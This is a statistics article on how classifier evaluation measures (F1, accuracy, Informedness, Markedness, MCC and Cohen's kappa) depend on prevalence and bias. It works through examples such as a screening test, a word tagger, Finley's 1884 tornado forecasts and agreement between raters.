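F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN). Like precision, it depends on prevalence. The screening test's F1 is 0.842 when half the people are sick and 0.016 when one in 1,000 is. Like recall, F1 can be high for a classifier that labels everything positive, but only if positives are common. None of the three measures uses the true negatives.

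*The Present Use of Statistics in the Evaluation of NLP Parsers* (Entwisle and Powers, 1998) gives an early example of this problem. It examines ENGCG, a parser that assigns words their grammatical roles. ENGCG treated "water" only as a noun, so it failed on the sentence "I water the plants". Entwisle and Powers estimated that "water" is a noun in perhaps 99% of its uses. Leaving out the verb would therefore improve the parser's statistics on almost any ordinary text, because it would output fewer wrong roles, even though it would handle English less well. *Evaluation Evaluation* (Powers, 2015) describes always choosing a word's most common role as a general practice for raising scores.

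Powers (2015), in *What the F-measure doesn't measure*, works the example with rounder numbers, in which "water" is a noun 90% of the time. If noun is the positive class, a tagger that always answers "noun" has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.90. Compare it with an invented tagger that recognises 90% of the nouns and 80% of the verbs, in 1,000 uses of the word:

| | Always "noun" | Tagger with some skill |
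|---|---|---|
| Nouns labelled noun (TP) | 900 | 810 |
| Nouns labelled verb (FN) | 0 | 90 |
| Verbs labelled noun (FP) | 100 | 20 |
| Verbs labelled verb (TN) | 0 | 80 |
| Recall | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Precision | 0.90 | 0.976 |
| F1 | 0.947 | 0.936 |
| J | 0 | 0.70 |

The tagger that ignores the sentence has the higher F1. The formula for F1 omits the 80 verbs that the other tagger gets right. They raise F1 only indirectly, because each is one fewer false positive. Avoiding a false positive raises F1 no more than avoiding a missed noun does, although nouns are nine times as common as verbs.

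The second tagger's table is the screening table with the class names swapped. If verbs are the positive class instead of nouns, its F1 falls from 0.936 to 0.593, while J stays at 0.70. The tagger that always outputs "noun" then has an F1 of zero. An F1 score therefore means little unless the reader knows which class is positive.

Markedness (M) is not a safe substitute for Informedness (J) here. When a tagger labels everything a noun, M is undefined because there are no verb labels to check. If the tagger then labels a single verb correctly and calls everything else a noun, M is 0.90, while J is 0.01.

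Baygin and colleagues vary only the number of true negatives in a table with 90 true positives, 10 false negatives and 10 false positives. Precision, recall and F1 therefore stay at 0.90. With 10,000 true negatives, J is 0.899 and the classifier is very good. With none, J is −0.10, which is worse than guessing, because the classifier flags every negative case but only 90% of the positive ones.

Leaving out the true negatives makes sense for some tasks. F1 comes from document search, where, as Christen and colleagues explain, only the relevant documents are of interest and the irrelevant ones can be so numerous that correct rejections would dominate any score that counted them. *What Is the Optimal Ranking Score Between Precision and Recall?* (2025) notes that in detection problems the share of true negatives is set to zero. When a program looks for objects in a photograph, for example, nobody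 can count all the places where it rightly found nothing. Powers concedes that F1 is "not unreasonable" for people who care about only one class. But both answers matter to a tagger's users.

F1 can rise while J falls, because recall and precision can both rise when J falls. Choosing a threshold by F1 can also give a different result from choosing it by J. Baygin and colleagues apply five thresholds to their scoring classifier. The threshold with the highest F1 (0.738) has the lowest J (0.743). The highest J (0.792) occurs at a lower threshold, where F1 is 0.643.

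### What someone acting on an alarm needs to know

A score that ignores prevalence is suitable for judging a classifier, but a doctor acting on a positive result needs to know how likely the patient is to be sick, which depends on how common the disease is among such patients. *The predictive receiver operating characteristic curve*, a paper on diagnostic tests, likewise says that sensitivity and specificity are suitable for assessing a technology, while decisions about patients usually need the predictive values (precision and its counterpart for negative results).

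Linn and Grunau illustrate this with a test for coronary disease that has a TPR of 0.60 and an FPR of 0.09. Three patients take it, and their doctors suspect the disease to different degrees beforehand:

| Probability of disease before the test | After a positive result | After a negative result | J | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 98% | 80% | 0.51 | 0.19 |
| 50% | 87% | 31% | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| 5% | 26% | 2% | 0.51 | 0.24 |

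J is the same in every row, but the results should lead to different decisions. The first patient is probably sick even after a negative result, and the third is probably healthy even after a positive one. M measures how much the test result changes the probability that the patient is sick, and it is highest for the second patient. M alone can't guide treatment, because the patient with the lowest M is also the most likely to be sick.

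The dependence of precision on prevalence is therefore information for the doctor, and for anyone else whose false alarms lead to an investigation or an unnecessary treatment. But this holds only for precision measured in the setting where the alarms occur. The precision of 0.91 that Huang and colleagues measured on first Fridays was correct for those days but badly wrong for the middle of the month.

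To calculate precision in a new place, you need its prevalence and both the TPR and the FPR, but J keeps only the difference between the two rates. At a prevalence of one in 1,000, a test with a TPR of 0.99 and an FPR of 0.01 has a J of 0.98 and a precision of 0.09. A test with a TPR of 0.98 and an FPR of 0 has the same J, but its precision is 1.

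## Accuracy: how the larger class sets the score

Unlike F1, accuracy does count the true negatives. Its formula averages TPR and 1 − FPR, weighted by the sizes of the two classes:

accuracy = π·TPR + (1 − π)·(1 − FPR).

In the screening example, healthy people make up nine tenths of the weight in accuracy. If the test missed all the sick people instead of a fifth of them, its accuracy would fall only from 0.89 to 0.81.

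Researchers still rely heavily on accuracy. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Accuracy was the most common measure for binary classifiers at two of them, and the area under the ROC curve was the most common at the third, a health conference.

### How little skill can add

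Powers also writes accuracy as 2π·recall + 1 − β − π. Recall is β + (1 − π)·J, and substituting this gives

accuracy = πβ + (1 − π)(1 − β) + 2π(1 − π)·J.

The terms without J are the guesser's expected accuracy, which is 0.764 at the screening test's bias. Skill adds the remaining 0.18 × 0.70 = 0.126.

The factor 2π(1 − π) limits what skill can add, and it shrinks as one class becomes rare:

| Prevalence | Added by a J of 1 | Accuracy of flagging no one |
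|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 0.0198 | 0.99 |
| 0.001 | 0.0020 | 0.999 |

At a prevalence of 1%, someone who flags 1% of people at random has an expected accuracy of 0.9802, so a perfect test can add only 0.0198. Someone who flags 3% at random can gain almost as much, 0.0196, by flagging 1% at random instead. When positives are this rare, accuracy depends far more on how many people a test flags than on whether those people are positive.

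### The always-negative rule

Baygin and colleagues compare a model with a rule that labels every case negative. Of the 10,000 cases, 100 are positive. The model finds 80 of these and raises 495 false alarms.

| | Cases flagged | Guesser's accuracy | Added by skill | Accuracy | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-negative rule | 0 | 0.990 | 0 | 0.990 | 0 |
| Model | 575 | 0.934 | 0.015 | 0.949 | 0.75 |

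The always-negative rule is more accurate, although it finds no positive cases. Compared with this rule, a classifier gains one correct label for each positive case it flags and loses one for each negative case it flags. It is therefore more accurate than the rule only if it has more true positives than false positives, which means a precision above one half. To achieve this while finding 80% of the positives, this model would need a false positive rate below about 0.8%, but its actual rate is 5%. The screening test has a precision of 0.471, so the always-negative rule is slightly more accurate.

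People who choose classifiers by accuracy may therefore end up with one that never predicts the rarer class, as *Learning When Training Data are Costly* (2011) warns. *The Accuracy Paradox* (2026) reports a real case. Its model gives each case a yes-or-no label for each of six enzyme classes, with every threshold at 0.50. The paper's figures for prevalence, accuracy and recall also determine J:

| Enzyme class | Prevalence | Accuracy | Recall | J |
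|---|---|---|---|---|
| EC5 | 0.145 | 0.862 | 0.106 | 0.10 |
| EC6 | 0.151 | 0.849 | 0 | 0 |
| EC2 | 0.801 | 0.801 | 1 | 0 |
| EC4 | 0.279 | 0.726 | 0.183 | 0.12 |
| EC1 | 0.668 | 0.699 | 0.872 | 0.22 |
| EC3 | 0.313 | 0.692 | 0.163 | 0.10 |

Measured by J, the model does best on EC1, but its accuracy on that class is the second lowest. It finds none of the EC6 positives and labels almost every case positive for EC2, yet these two classes have the second and third highest accuracies. The area under the ROC curve is 0.586 for EC6 and 0.581 for EC2, so the model's scores do contain a little information, which is lost at the shared threshold of 0.50.

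### Finley's tornadoes

Finley's forecasts of 1884 are the best-known example of this problem. He predicted twice a day whether conditions in each of 18 districts of the central and eastern United States favoured tornadoes. His paper contains no two-by-two table, but Murphy assembled one from its monthly figures after correcting an apparent error in one total. Stephenson (2000), in *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, gives the same counts:

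| | Tornado forecast | No tornado forecast | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado observed | 28 | 23 | 51 |
| No tornado observed | 72 | 2,680 | 2,752 |
| Total | 100 | 2,703 | 2,803 |

Finley's accuracy was 2,708/2,803, or 0.966. The geologist G. K. Gilbert pointed out two months later that someone who never forecast a tornado would have scored 2,752/2,803, or 0.982. Finley's J is 28/51 − 72/2,752 = 0.523, the value Peirce obtained, while never forecasting a tornado has a J of zero. A guesser who issued 100 tornado warnings at random could expect an accuracy of 0.947, so Finley's considerable skill added only 0.019 to his accuracy.

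Gilbert thought Finley's mistake was to treat forecasts of tornadoes and of quiet weather as equally difficult. Doolittle objected in 1888 that Finley should not have averaged two such different kinds of forecast at all. Only 28% of Finley's tornado forecasts were correct, compared with 99.1% of his forecasts of no tornado. Since he forecast no tornado 27 times as often, the average barely reflects how accurate his tornado forecasts were.

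Stephenson shows how Finley could have raised his accuracy without learning anything about the weather. Whenever he was about to forecast a tornado, he could have tossed a coin and kept the forecast only if it came up heads. Stephenson's version drops 49% of the tornado forecasts, which leaves about 14 hits and 37 false alarms. Finley would have lost 14 correct tornado forecasts but avoided 35 false alarms, so his accuracy would have risen to 0.974, while J would have fallen by half, to 0.261.

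### When accuracy rises and J falls

Suppose that someone changes a classifier so that its FPR falls by δ and its TPR falls by ε, on the same data. Accuracy then changes by (1 − π)·δ − π·ε, and J changes by δ − ε. Accuracy rises if ε/δ is below (1 − π)/π, the number of negatives for each positive. J falls if ε/δ is above 1. Both happen when

1 < ε/δ < (1 − π)/π.

The upper limit is 9 at a prevalence of 10%, 99 at 1%, and 54 for Finley's data. The coin tosses lower TPR by 0.275 and FPR by 0.0127, a ratio of about 22, well within the range of 1 to 54. If the two classes are the same size, both limits are 1, so accuracy and Informedness cannot move in opposite directions.

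No coin is necessary, because raising a threshold can have the same effect. The scoring classifier of Baygin and colleagues has 200 positives among its 2,000 test cases, so the upper limit is 9:

| Threshold | TPR | FPR | Correct labels | J | ε/δ from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.280 | 0.95 | 0.193 | 1,642 | 0.757 | |
| 0.353 | 0.92 | 0.133 | 1,745 | 0.787 | 0.50 |
| 0.415 | 0.89 | 0.098 | 1,802 | 0.792 | 0.86 |
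| 0.500 | 0.82 | 0.060 | 1,856 | 0.760 | 1.85 |
| 0.568 | 0.78 | 0.037 | 1,889 | 0.743 | 1.76 |

Accuracy rises at every step. J rises with it for the first two steps, where ε/δ is below 1, and then falls.

### A wedge in the ROC plane

*The Geometry of ROC Space* (Flach, 2003) compares measures by their isometrics, which are lines through points of equal score in the ROC plane. The isometrics of J are parallel to the diagonal, with a slope of 1. Those of accuracy are also parallel to one another, but their slope is (1 − π)/π. A classifier that moves up one of these accuracy lines keeps the same accuracy because it gains as many true positives as false positives.

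The screening test is at (0.10, 0.80), and the prevalence is 0.10. To the left of this point, the line of equal J falls gently and meets the left edge of the plane at a TPR of 0.70. The line of equal accuracy has a slope of 9, so it falls steeply and meets the bottom edge at an FPR of 0.011. Any classifier in the wedge between these lines has a higher accuracy than the screening test but a lower J. For example, a more cautious test that flags 60% of the sick and 5% of the healthy has an accuracy of 0.915 and a J of 0.55.

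The wedge contains the bottom left corner, which represents the always-negative rule. At a prevalence of 1%, the line of equal accuracy has a slope of 99 and is almost vertical, so nearly every point below and to the left of the classifier has higher accuracy. Those in the wedge also have lower J. The two lines form a second wedge above and to the right of the classifier, where J is higher and accuracy is lower.

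The same lines show which threshold maximises each measure. *ROC Analysis* (Flach, 2016) maximises accuracy by sliding a line of equal accuracy down from the top left corner until it touches the classifier's ROC curve. When positives are rare, this line is steep and usually touches the curve near the bottom left, at a threshold that flags few cases. A line of equal J usually touches it further up and to the right.

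### When positives are common

If positives outnumber negatives, (1 − π)/π is below 1 and the lines of equal accuracy are flatter than the lines of equal J. Accuracy can then rise while J falls if the classifier labels *more* cases positive. If TPR rises by ε and FPR rises by δ, this happens when

(1 − π)/π < ε/δ < 1.

At a prevalence of 0.90, a change that raises TPR by 0.05 and FPR by 0.20 increases accuracy by 0.025 and lowers J by 0.15. At this prevalence, changes that raise accuracy but lower J move a classifier towards the top right corner of the ROC plot, where it labels everything positive. The tagger that always calls "water" a noun is in that corner and has an accuracy of 0.90, while the tagger with some skill has an accuracy of 0.89.

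### The same classifier in a new population

A prevalence shift changes accuracy even though the classifier stays the same. Rearranging the formula gives

accuracy = (1 − FPR) + π·(TPR + FPR − 1),

so accuracy changes with prevalence at the rate TPR + FPR − 1. It starts at 1 − FPR when nobody is sick and ends at TPR when everybody is. For the screening test the rate is −0.10, and Baygin and colleagues find that accuracy for a classifier with these rates rises from 0.850 to 0.900 as prevalence falls from 0.5 to 0.001.

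The rate can also be positive. At its threshold of 0.28, the scoring classifier flags 95% of positives and 19.3% of negatives, so its accuracy rises by 0.143 for each unit of prevalence. If the disease became rarer, this classifier would become less accurate and the screening test would become more accurate. Their ranking depends on prevalence too:

| Prevalence | Accuracy of the screening test | Accuracy of the scoring classifier |
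|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.890 | 0.821 |
| 0.38 | 0.862 | 0.861 |
| 0.50 | 0.850 | 0.878 |

Accuracy is independent of prevalence only when the classifier is equally accurate on both classes (TPR + FPR = 1). Such classifiers lie on the ROC plane's diagonal from top left to bottom right. For all others, *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) concludes that comparing accuracies from samples with different prevalences is generally not meaningful.

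One remedy is balanced accuracy, which is accuracy calculated as if the classes were the same size. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) describes it as accuracy adjusted for prevalence. On a balanced test set, it equals ordinary accuracy.

### When accuracy counts the right thing

Most people who use a classifier don't have a balanced population, and some of them want as few errors as possible. Suppose an office sorts 10,000 documents, 100 of which belong in a special file, and a clerk corrects each mistake at the same cost. A classifier with the rates of Baygin and colleagues' model would make 515 mistakes, compared with 100 if every document went in the ordinary file. The office should do without the classifier, as its lower accuracy indicates, even though its J is 0.75.

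The *Consequentialist Critique* makes this exact. Let a false positive cost c and a false negative cost 1 − c, and call the average cost per case R. When c is one half, each error costs one half, so R is half the error rate and

accuracy = 1 − 2R.

According to the paper, maximising accuracy is the same as minimising cost only if error costs are balanced and prevalence is stable, and real problems rarely meet these conditions. For example, most people would think a missed tornado is worse than a false alarm.

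Dyrland, Lundervold and Porta Mana (2022), in *Does the evaluation stand up to evaluation?*, defend accuracy against balanced accuracy. They argue from decision theory that a score should be a sum of the four confusion-matrix cells, each multiplied by a fixed value set by the problem. Accuracy fits this form, with a value of 1 for each correct label and 0 for each error, so there are problems for which it ranks every pair of classifiers correctly. The researchers say no such problem exists for balanced accuracy. The same must then be true of J, which is balanced accuracy rescaled.

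This objection applies only when the class mix can vary. In J, each true positive is worth one divided by the number of positives, so its value changes from one test set to another. On a single test set that value is fixed, so J also meets the requirement, and it is the right score for someone who thinks a miss is (1 − π)/π times as bad as a false alarm. The objection does show that J, like accuracy, assumes how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm.

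J alone is also not enough to work out how many errors to expect. At a prevalence of 0.10, a test with a J of 0.70 might flag 70% of the sick and none of the healthy, and so be wrong about 3 people in 100. Another test with the same J might flag all of the sick and 30% of the healthy, and be wrong about 27 in 100.

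## Cohen's kappa: what its correction for chance leaves in

The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed kappa (κ) in 1960 to measure how much two people agree, beyond chance, when they sort the same cases into classes. Machine learning researchers use it to compare a classifier's labels with the true classes, so the proportion of cases where the two agree is the classifier's accuracy.

Like J, kappa has an expected value of zero for a guesser and doesn't change when the names of the two classes are swapped. But it still depends on prevalence and bias, and it can rise while J falls.

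### From accuracy to kappa

Let E be the expected accuracy of a guesser with the same bias as the classifier. Then

κ = (accuracy − E) / (1 − E).

For the screening test, the calculation goes as follows:

1. The test labels 890 of the 1,000 people correctly, so its accuracy is 0.89.
2. A guesser who also flags 170 people has an expected accuracy of 0.764, which is E.
3. The test beats this guesser by 0.89 − 0.764 = 0.126.
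4. Perfect accuracy would beat the guesser by 1 − 0.764 = 0.236, so κ is 0.126/0.236, or 0.534.

The guesser would make 236 mistakes and the test makes 110. Kappa is the share of the guesser's mistakes that the test avoids.

J and kappa both divide the same 126 extra correct labels, but by different numbers. J divides by 180, which is how many more people a perfect test labels correctly than a guesser who flags 100 people. Kappa divides by 236, which is the same difference for a guesser who flags 170. But a test that flags 170 people can't be perfect when only 100 are sick. At best it finds all 100 and raises 70 false alarms, for a κ of 0.70. A classifier can reach a κ of 1 only if its bias equals the prevalence.

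### One numerator, four measures

Write the four cells as shares of all cases, and let

D = TP·TN − FP·FN.

For the screening test, D is 0.08 × 0.81 − 0.09 × 0.02 = 0.063. Because the four shares add up to 1, D also equals TP − πβ, the covariance between true class and label. Per 1,000 people, the test correctly labels 63 more sick people and 63 more healthy people than the guesser does, so its accuracy exceeds E by 2D.

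Powers shows in *The Problem with Kappa* that four measures divide D by different quantities:

| Measure | D divided by | Screening test |
|---|---|---|
| J | π(1 − π) | 0.063 / 0.0900 = 0.700 |
| Markedness, M | β(1 − β) | 0.063 / 0.1411 = 0.446 |
| Matthews correlation, MCC | √(π(1 − π)·β(1 − β)) | 0.063 / 0.1127 = 0.559 |
| κ | half of π(1 − β) + β(1 − π) | 0.063 / 0.1180 = 0.534 |

MCC is the Pearson correlation between true class and label, each coded as 1 or 0. It equals their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations. Swapping the true classes and the labels leaves MCC and κ unchanged but exchanges the values of J and M.

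Delgado and Tibau (2019), in *Why Cohen's Kappa should be avoided as performance measure in classification*, point out another link between κ and MCC. The guesser would miss 83 sick people and raise 153 false alarms. The test makes 63 fewer mistakes of each kind, which cuts the misses by 76% and the false alarms by 41%. κ is the harmonic mean of these two proportions, and MCC is their geometric mean. The harmonic mean of positive numbers never exceeds their geometric mean, so κ is never above MCC for a better-than-chance classifier. κ and MCC are equal when bias equals prevalence.

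### When kappa is above or below J

Since D = π(1 − π)·J, kappa can be written as

κ = 2π(1 − π)·J / [π(1 − β) + β(1 − π)].

(Powers's 2011 article misprints the version in terms of bias.) Kappa equals J when the denominator is 2π(1 − π). Subtracting the denominator from 2π(1 − π) leaves

(π − β)(1 − 2π).

This expression is zero, and κ equals J, if bias equals prevalence or the classes are the same size. For a better-than-chance classifier, κ is above J when the expression is positive and below J when it is negative. It is positive when bias is further from one half than prevalence is, on the same side. When positives are rare, for example, the classifier must flag fewer cases than there are positives.

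Here are four tests with the same J at a prevalence of 0.10:

| | TPR | FPR | β | J | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags no healthy people | 0.70 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.70 | 0.808 |
| Flags as many people as are sick | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.700 |
| Screening test | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.70 | 0.534 |
| Flags all the sick | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.318 |

*High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017) repeats a common rule of thumb that a kappa above 0.6 indicates high agreement and one below 0.4 indicates discordance. By that rule, the test that flags no healthy people is very good and the test that flags all the sick is poor, although both have the same J.

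There is a limit to how far κ can exceed J. When positives are the minority, κ is highest for a given J if the classifier has no false positives. Bias is then πJ, and the formula becomes

κ = 2(1 − π)·J / [1 + (1 − 2π)·J].

As positives become rarer, this approaches 2J/(1 + J) from below, which is 0.824 for a J of 0.70. The same limit applies when negatives are the minority. There is no similar lower limit, because κ can fall close to zero when positives are rare enough, even if J is high.

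Kappa can therefore move against J on a single test set. A more cautious test that flags 60% of the sick and 2% of the healthy has a lower J than the screening test (0.58 versus 0.70) but a higher κ (0.643 versus 0.534). The same happens when someone raises the threshold of the scoring classifier that Baygin and colleagues constructed:

| Threshold | β | J | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.280 | 0.269 | 0.757 | 0.432 |
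| 0.353 | 0.212 | 0.787 | 0.526 |
| 0.415 | 0.177 | 0.792 | 0.590 |
| 0.500 | 0.136 | 0.760 | 0.655 |
| 0.568 | 0.112 | 0.743 | 0.707 |

Kappa rises at every step, as accuracy does. Subtracting chance agreement hasn't removed the advantage of flagging fewer cases when positives are rare.

### How much of the labelling is guesswork?

Any score K can be treated as a kappa with its own expected accuracy. Powers rearranges the definition to find it:

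E = (accuracy − K) / (1 − K).

Substituting the screening test's J gives 0.19/0.30, or 0.633, whereas kappa uses 0.764. The lower figure comes from the know-or-guess model, in which the test's result is always right for 70% of people and a guess for the rest, with "sick" guessed one third of the time. Those guesses are right 0.10 × 1/3 + 0.90 × 2/3 = 63.3% of the time.

Kappa instead uses the share of people flagged, 17%, as the rate of guessing. But in the know-or-guess model, 70 of the 170 flagged people are sick people whom the test detected without guessing, so kappa counts these detections as guesses.

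*Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* (Westover, Westover and Westover, 2024) similarly objects that kappa's chance term assumes that raters always guess. Two experts may correctly recognize that most cases are positive and label them so, but kappa treats the resulting agreement as what chance would produce.

Their alternative starts from a model by the statistician Kilem Gwet, in which raters always get easy cases right and toss a fair coin on hard ones. Two raters would then disagree on half the hard cases and agree by chance on the other half, so the estimated rate of chance agreement equals the observed rate of disagreement, d. The resulting coefficient is (1 − 2d)/(1 − d), which depends only on how often the raters agree.

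That makes it a poor score for classifiers. The screening test disagrees with the truth on 11% of people and scores 0.876, while a test that flags no one disagrees on 10% and scores 0.889. The objection to kappa's chance term is fair, but this replacement again gives the higher score to the test that flags no one.

### High agreement, low kappa

The best-known complaint about kappa comes from the physician Alvan Feinstein and the psychologist Domenic Cicchetti, who described two paradoxes in 1990. One is that raters can agree on most cases and still have a low kappa. Baygin and colleagues illustrate it with two tables of 100 cases. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, use the same pair with the raters exchanged, and add a more extreme table. They also calculate Gwet's coefficient, AC1, and Bangdiwala's own B-statistic:

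| TP / FN / FP / TN | Agreement | κ | J | AC1 | B-statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 / 6 / 9 / 45 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| 80 / 5 / 10 / 5 | 0.85 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| 90 / 5 / 5 / 0 | 0.90 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0.89 | 0.895 |

Agreement of 85% means different things in the two populations, so the table with 80 true positives is not paradoxical. If the counts are treated as a classifier's results, the classifier correctly labels 40 of 46 positives and 45 of 54 negatives in the balanced table, so J is 0.870 − 0.167 = 0.70. In the skewed table it correctly labels 80 of 85 positives but only 5 of 15 negatives, so J is 0.941 − 0.667 = 0.27. Labelling everything positive would also be right 85% of the time in the skewed table, but only 46% of the time in the balanced one.

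Informedness therefore supports kappa here. If we treat the other rater's labels as the truth, J for the skewed table becomes 0.39, still far below 0.70.

Shankar and Bangdiwala recommend the B-statistic because it stays closer to the observed agreement. But both it and AC1 are higher for the skewed table than for the balanced one. Both are highest for the table with 90 true positives, where the raters never agree on a negative case. In that table, each rater is slightly *less* likely to label a case positive when the other does. AC1's estimate of chance agreement falls when nearly all the labels are in one class. It is 0.22 for the skewed table, compared with 0.78 for kappa.

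Zec and colleagues found the paradox in their own data, where three evaluators classified 57 medical trials as randomising either individuals or whole communities. Agreement was 84%, κ was 0.04 and AC1 was 0.88, and the researchers suggest that AC1 might always be appropriate. But one evaluator put all 57 trials in the "individual" category, while the other two identified four and six community trials. High agreement of this kind is not evidence that the evaluators can recognise a community trial. *Comparing Agreement Indices to Assess Inter-Observer Reliability*, a 2026 study of animal-welfare ratings by three observers, reports the same pattern of high agreement and very low kappa-type scores.

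Reporting agreement on each class separately avoids the problem. De Vet, Mokkink and colleagues (2013) recommend this for doctors in *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ*. Agreement on positives is the same as F1, and agreement on negatives is F1 with the classes swapped. In the balanced table the two figures are 0.84 and 0.86. In the skewed table they are 0.91 and 0.40, so a doctor can see which diagnosis is unreliable.

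Feinstein and Cicchetti's other paradox is that kappa can be higher when two raters use the positive label at different rates. *On Marginal Dependencies of the 2 × 2 Kappa* (2014) explains that raters with similar rates usually have more expected chance agreement, so the same observed agreement earns them a lower kappa. Shankar and Bangdiwala compare two such tables, again of 100 cases:

| TP / FN / FP / TN | π | β | Agreement | κ | J |
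|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 / 15 / 25 / 15 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.125 |
| 25 / 35 / 5 / 35 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.292 |

They consider the higher kappa for the mismatched rates undesirable, but J is again higher for those rates too. With a bias of 0.70, the classifier flags 75% of positives but also 62.5% of negatives. With a bias of 0.30, it flags 42% of positives and only 12.5% of negatives, so its labels distinguish the classes better even though it misses many positives.

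### A classifier in the opposite population

Powers's own case against kappa uses simulated classifiers that follow the know-or-guess model. In the simulation, 80% of cases are positive. A classifier knows the answer 15% of the time and otherwise guesses "positive" at a rate of 20%. It labels 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20 = 29% of cases positive. J is 0.15, as it should be, but

κ = 0.32 × 0.15 / (0.80 × 0.71 + 0.29 × 0.20) = 0.048/0.626 = 0.077.

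If the classifier guessed "positive" 80% of the time, its bias would match the prevalence and κ would also be 0.15.

An older version of kappa, which William Scott proposed in 1955 and Joseph Fleiss later extended to more than two raters, does worse. It calculates chance agreement as if both raters used the positive label at the same rate, the average of π and β. For the classifier with a bias of 29%, it gives −0.17. A classifier that labels 20% of cases positive at random gets −0.36 instead of zero.

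The formula that Powers prints for Scott's version cannot produce these negative values, because it divides D by a positive number. With p as the average of π and β, the correct formula is

[D − (π − β)²/4] / [p(1 − p)].

The subtracted term penalises any difference between bias and prevalence. This makes sense if the two raters should use each label equally often, but it can hide a classifier's skill.

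From such examples, Powers concludes that moving a system to a population with the opposite skew roughly halves Cohen's kappa and reverses the sign of Fleiss's, while J stays the same. This is true of the weak classifier in the example. Keeping the prevalence at 80% and the guessing rate at 20% but increasing the share of known answers gives a different result:

| J | β | κ | κ as a share of J | Scott's version |
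|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.077 | 0.51 | −0.17 |
| 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.414 | 0.69 | 0.38 |
| 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.809 | 0.90 | 0.81 |

A good classifier guesses less often, so the mismatch in its guesses has less effect. At J = 0.60, κ falls by about a third, and Scott's version stays positive.

The size of the fall also depends on how unequal the classes are. If 90% of cases are positive and the classifier guesses "positive" 10% of the time, a J of 0.15 gives a κ of only 0.037, about a quarter of J. Kappa does depend on the population, but the halving describes weak classifiers when one class is four times as common as the other.

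### Below zero, kappa can reward more mistakes

Delgado and Tibau make a stronger claim, that a worse classifier can get a higher kappa even when MCC ranks the two correctly. They compare the two measures algebraically on families of two-by-two tables and then numerically on tables with three classes. In one family, the table has one true positive, one false positive and one true negative, while the number of false negatives grows:

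| False negatives | Positive cases | MCC | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | −0.30 | −0.207 |
| 10 | 11 | −0.41 | −0.144 |
| 100 | 101 | −0.49 | −0.019 |

MCC falls steadily as the classifier misses more positives, and so does J, which equals MCC throughout this family. Kappa falls until there are about four false negatives and then rises towards zero. A similar disagreement appears in a family of three-class tables, where MCC falls from −0.388 to −0.486 and kappa rises from −0.100 to −0.010 as the errors become more concentrated in one cell. Delgado and Tibau find the disagreement when the entropy of the errors, a measure of how evenly the errors spread over the cells, shrinks to zero. They conclude that researchers should not use kappa to compare classifiers.

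These reversals matter less than that conclusion suggests, because they all happen when κ is below zero, where the classifier does worse than guessing. In a two-by-two table, an extra false negative raises the denominator of κ and lowers the numerator, or leaves the numerator unchanged if there are no false positives. That always lowers a positive κ. The larger denominator can raise κ towards zero only when the numerator is negative.

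Delgado and Tibau also say the problem arises with the same true classes, but the family above uses different test sets, since the number of positives grows from 2 to 101 while the number of negatives stays at 2.

Kappa and MCC can disagree above zero on a single test set, but MCC is not always the one that agrees with J. Take a very cautious test that flags 35 of the 100 sick people and none of the 900 healthy ones:

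| | TPR | FPR | J | MCC | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening test | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.559 | 0.534 |
| Very cautious test | 0.35 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.571 | 0.492 |

The cautious test scores slightly higher on MCC, while the screening test scores higher on kappa and J. Delgado and Tibau's results show that kappa and MCC rank tables in the same order when none has false positives, and that the two scores then differ by at most about 0.13.

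### Agreement between raters

Kappa's defenders accept that it depends on prevalence. The statistician Werner Vach argued in 2005 that this is no reason to reject kappa, because the dependence follows from comparing agreement with chance. In a related reply to Gwet, reported in *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (Moons and Vandervieren, 2025), Kraemer and colleagues argued that no measurement can easily achieve high reliability in a population whose members are nearly all alike.

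Suppose two doctors examine the same patients without knowing who is sick. Each flags 80% of the sick and 10% of the healthy, and their errors are independent within each group.

| Prevalence | Agreement | Second doctor flags patient if the first does | Second doctor flags patient if the first doesn't | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.750 | 0.722 | 0.227 | 0.495 |
| 0.10 | 0.806 | 0.429 | 0.117 | 0.313 |
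| 0.01 | 0.819 | 0.152 | 0.102 | 0.051 |

As the disease becomes rarer, the doctors agree more often, but one doctor's opinion becomes a weaker predictor of the other's. At a prevalence of 1%, the second doctor flags 15% of the patients whom the first flags and 10% of those whom the first clears. Because the two doctors flag patients equally often, κ equals the difference between these two rates. A hospital that wants to know whether a second examination would repeat the first result needs a score that falls as this difference shrinks.

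The same low kappa is a poor measure of how well either doctor separates sick people from healthy ones. Each doctor has a J of 0.70 in every row, so the doctors in the second population, where κ is 0.051, are no worse than those in the population where κ is 0.495.

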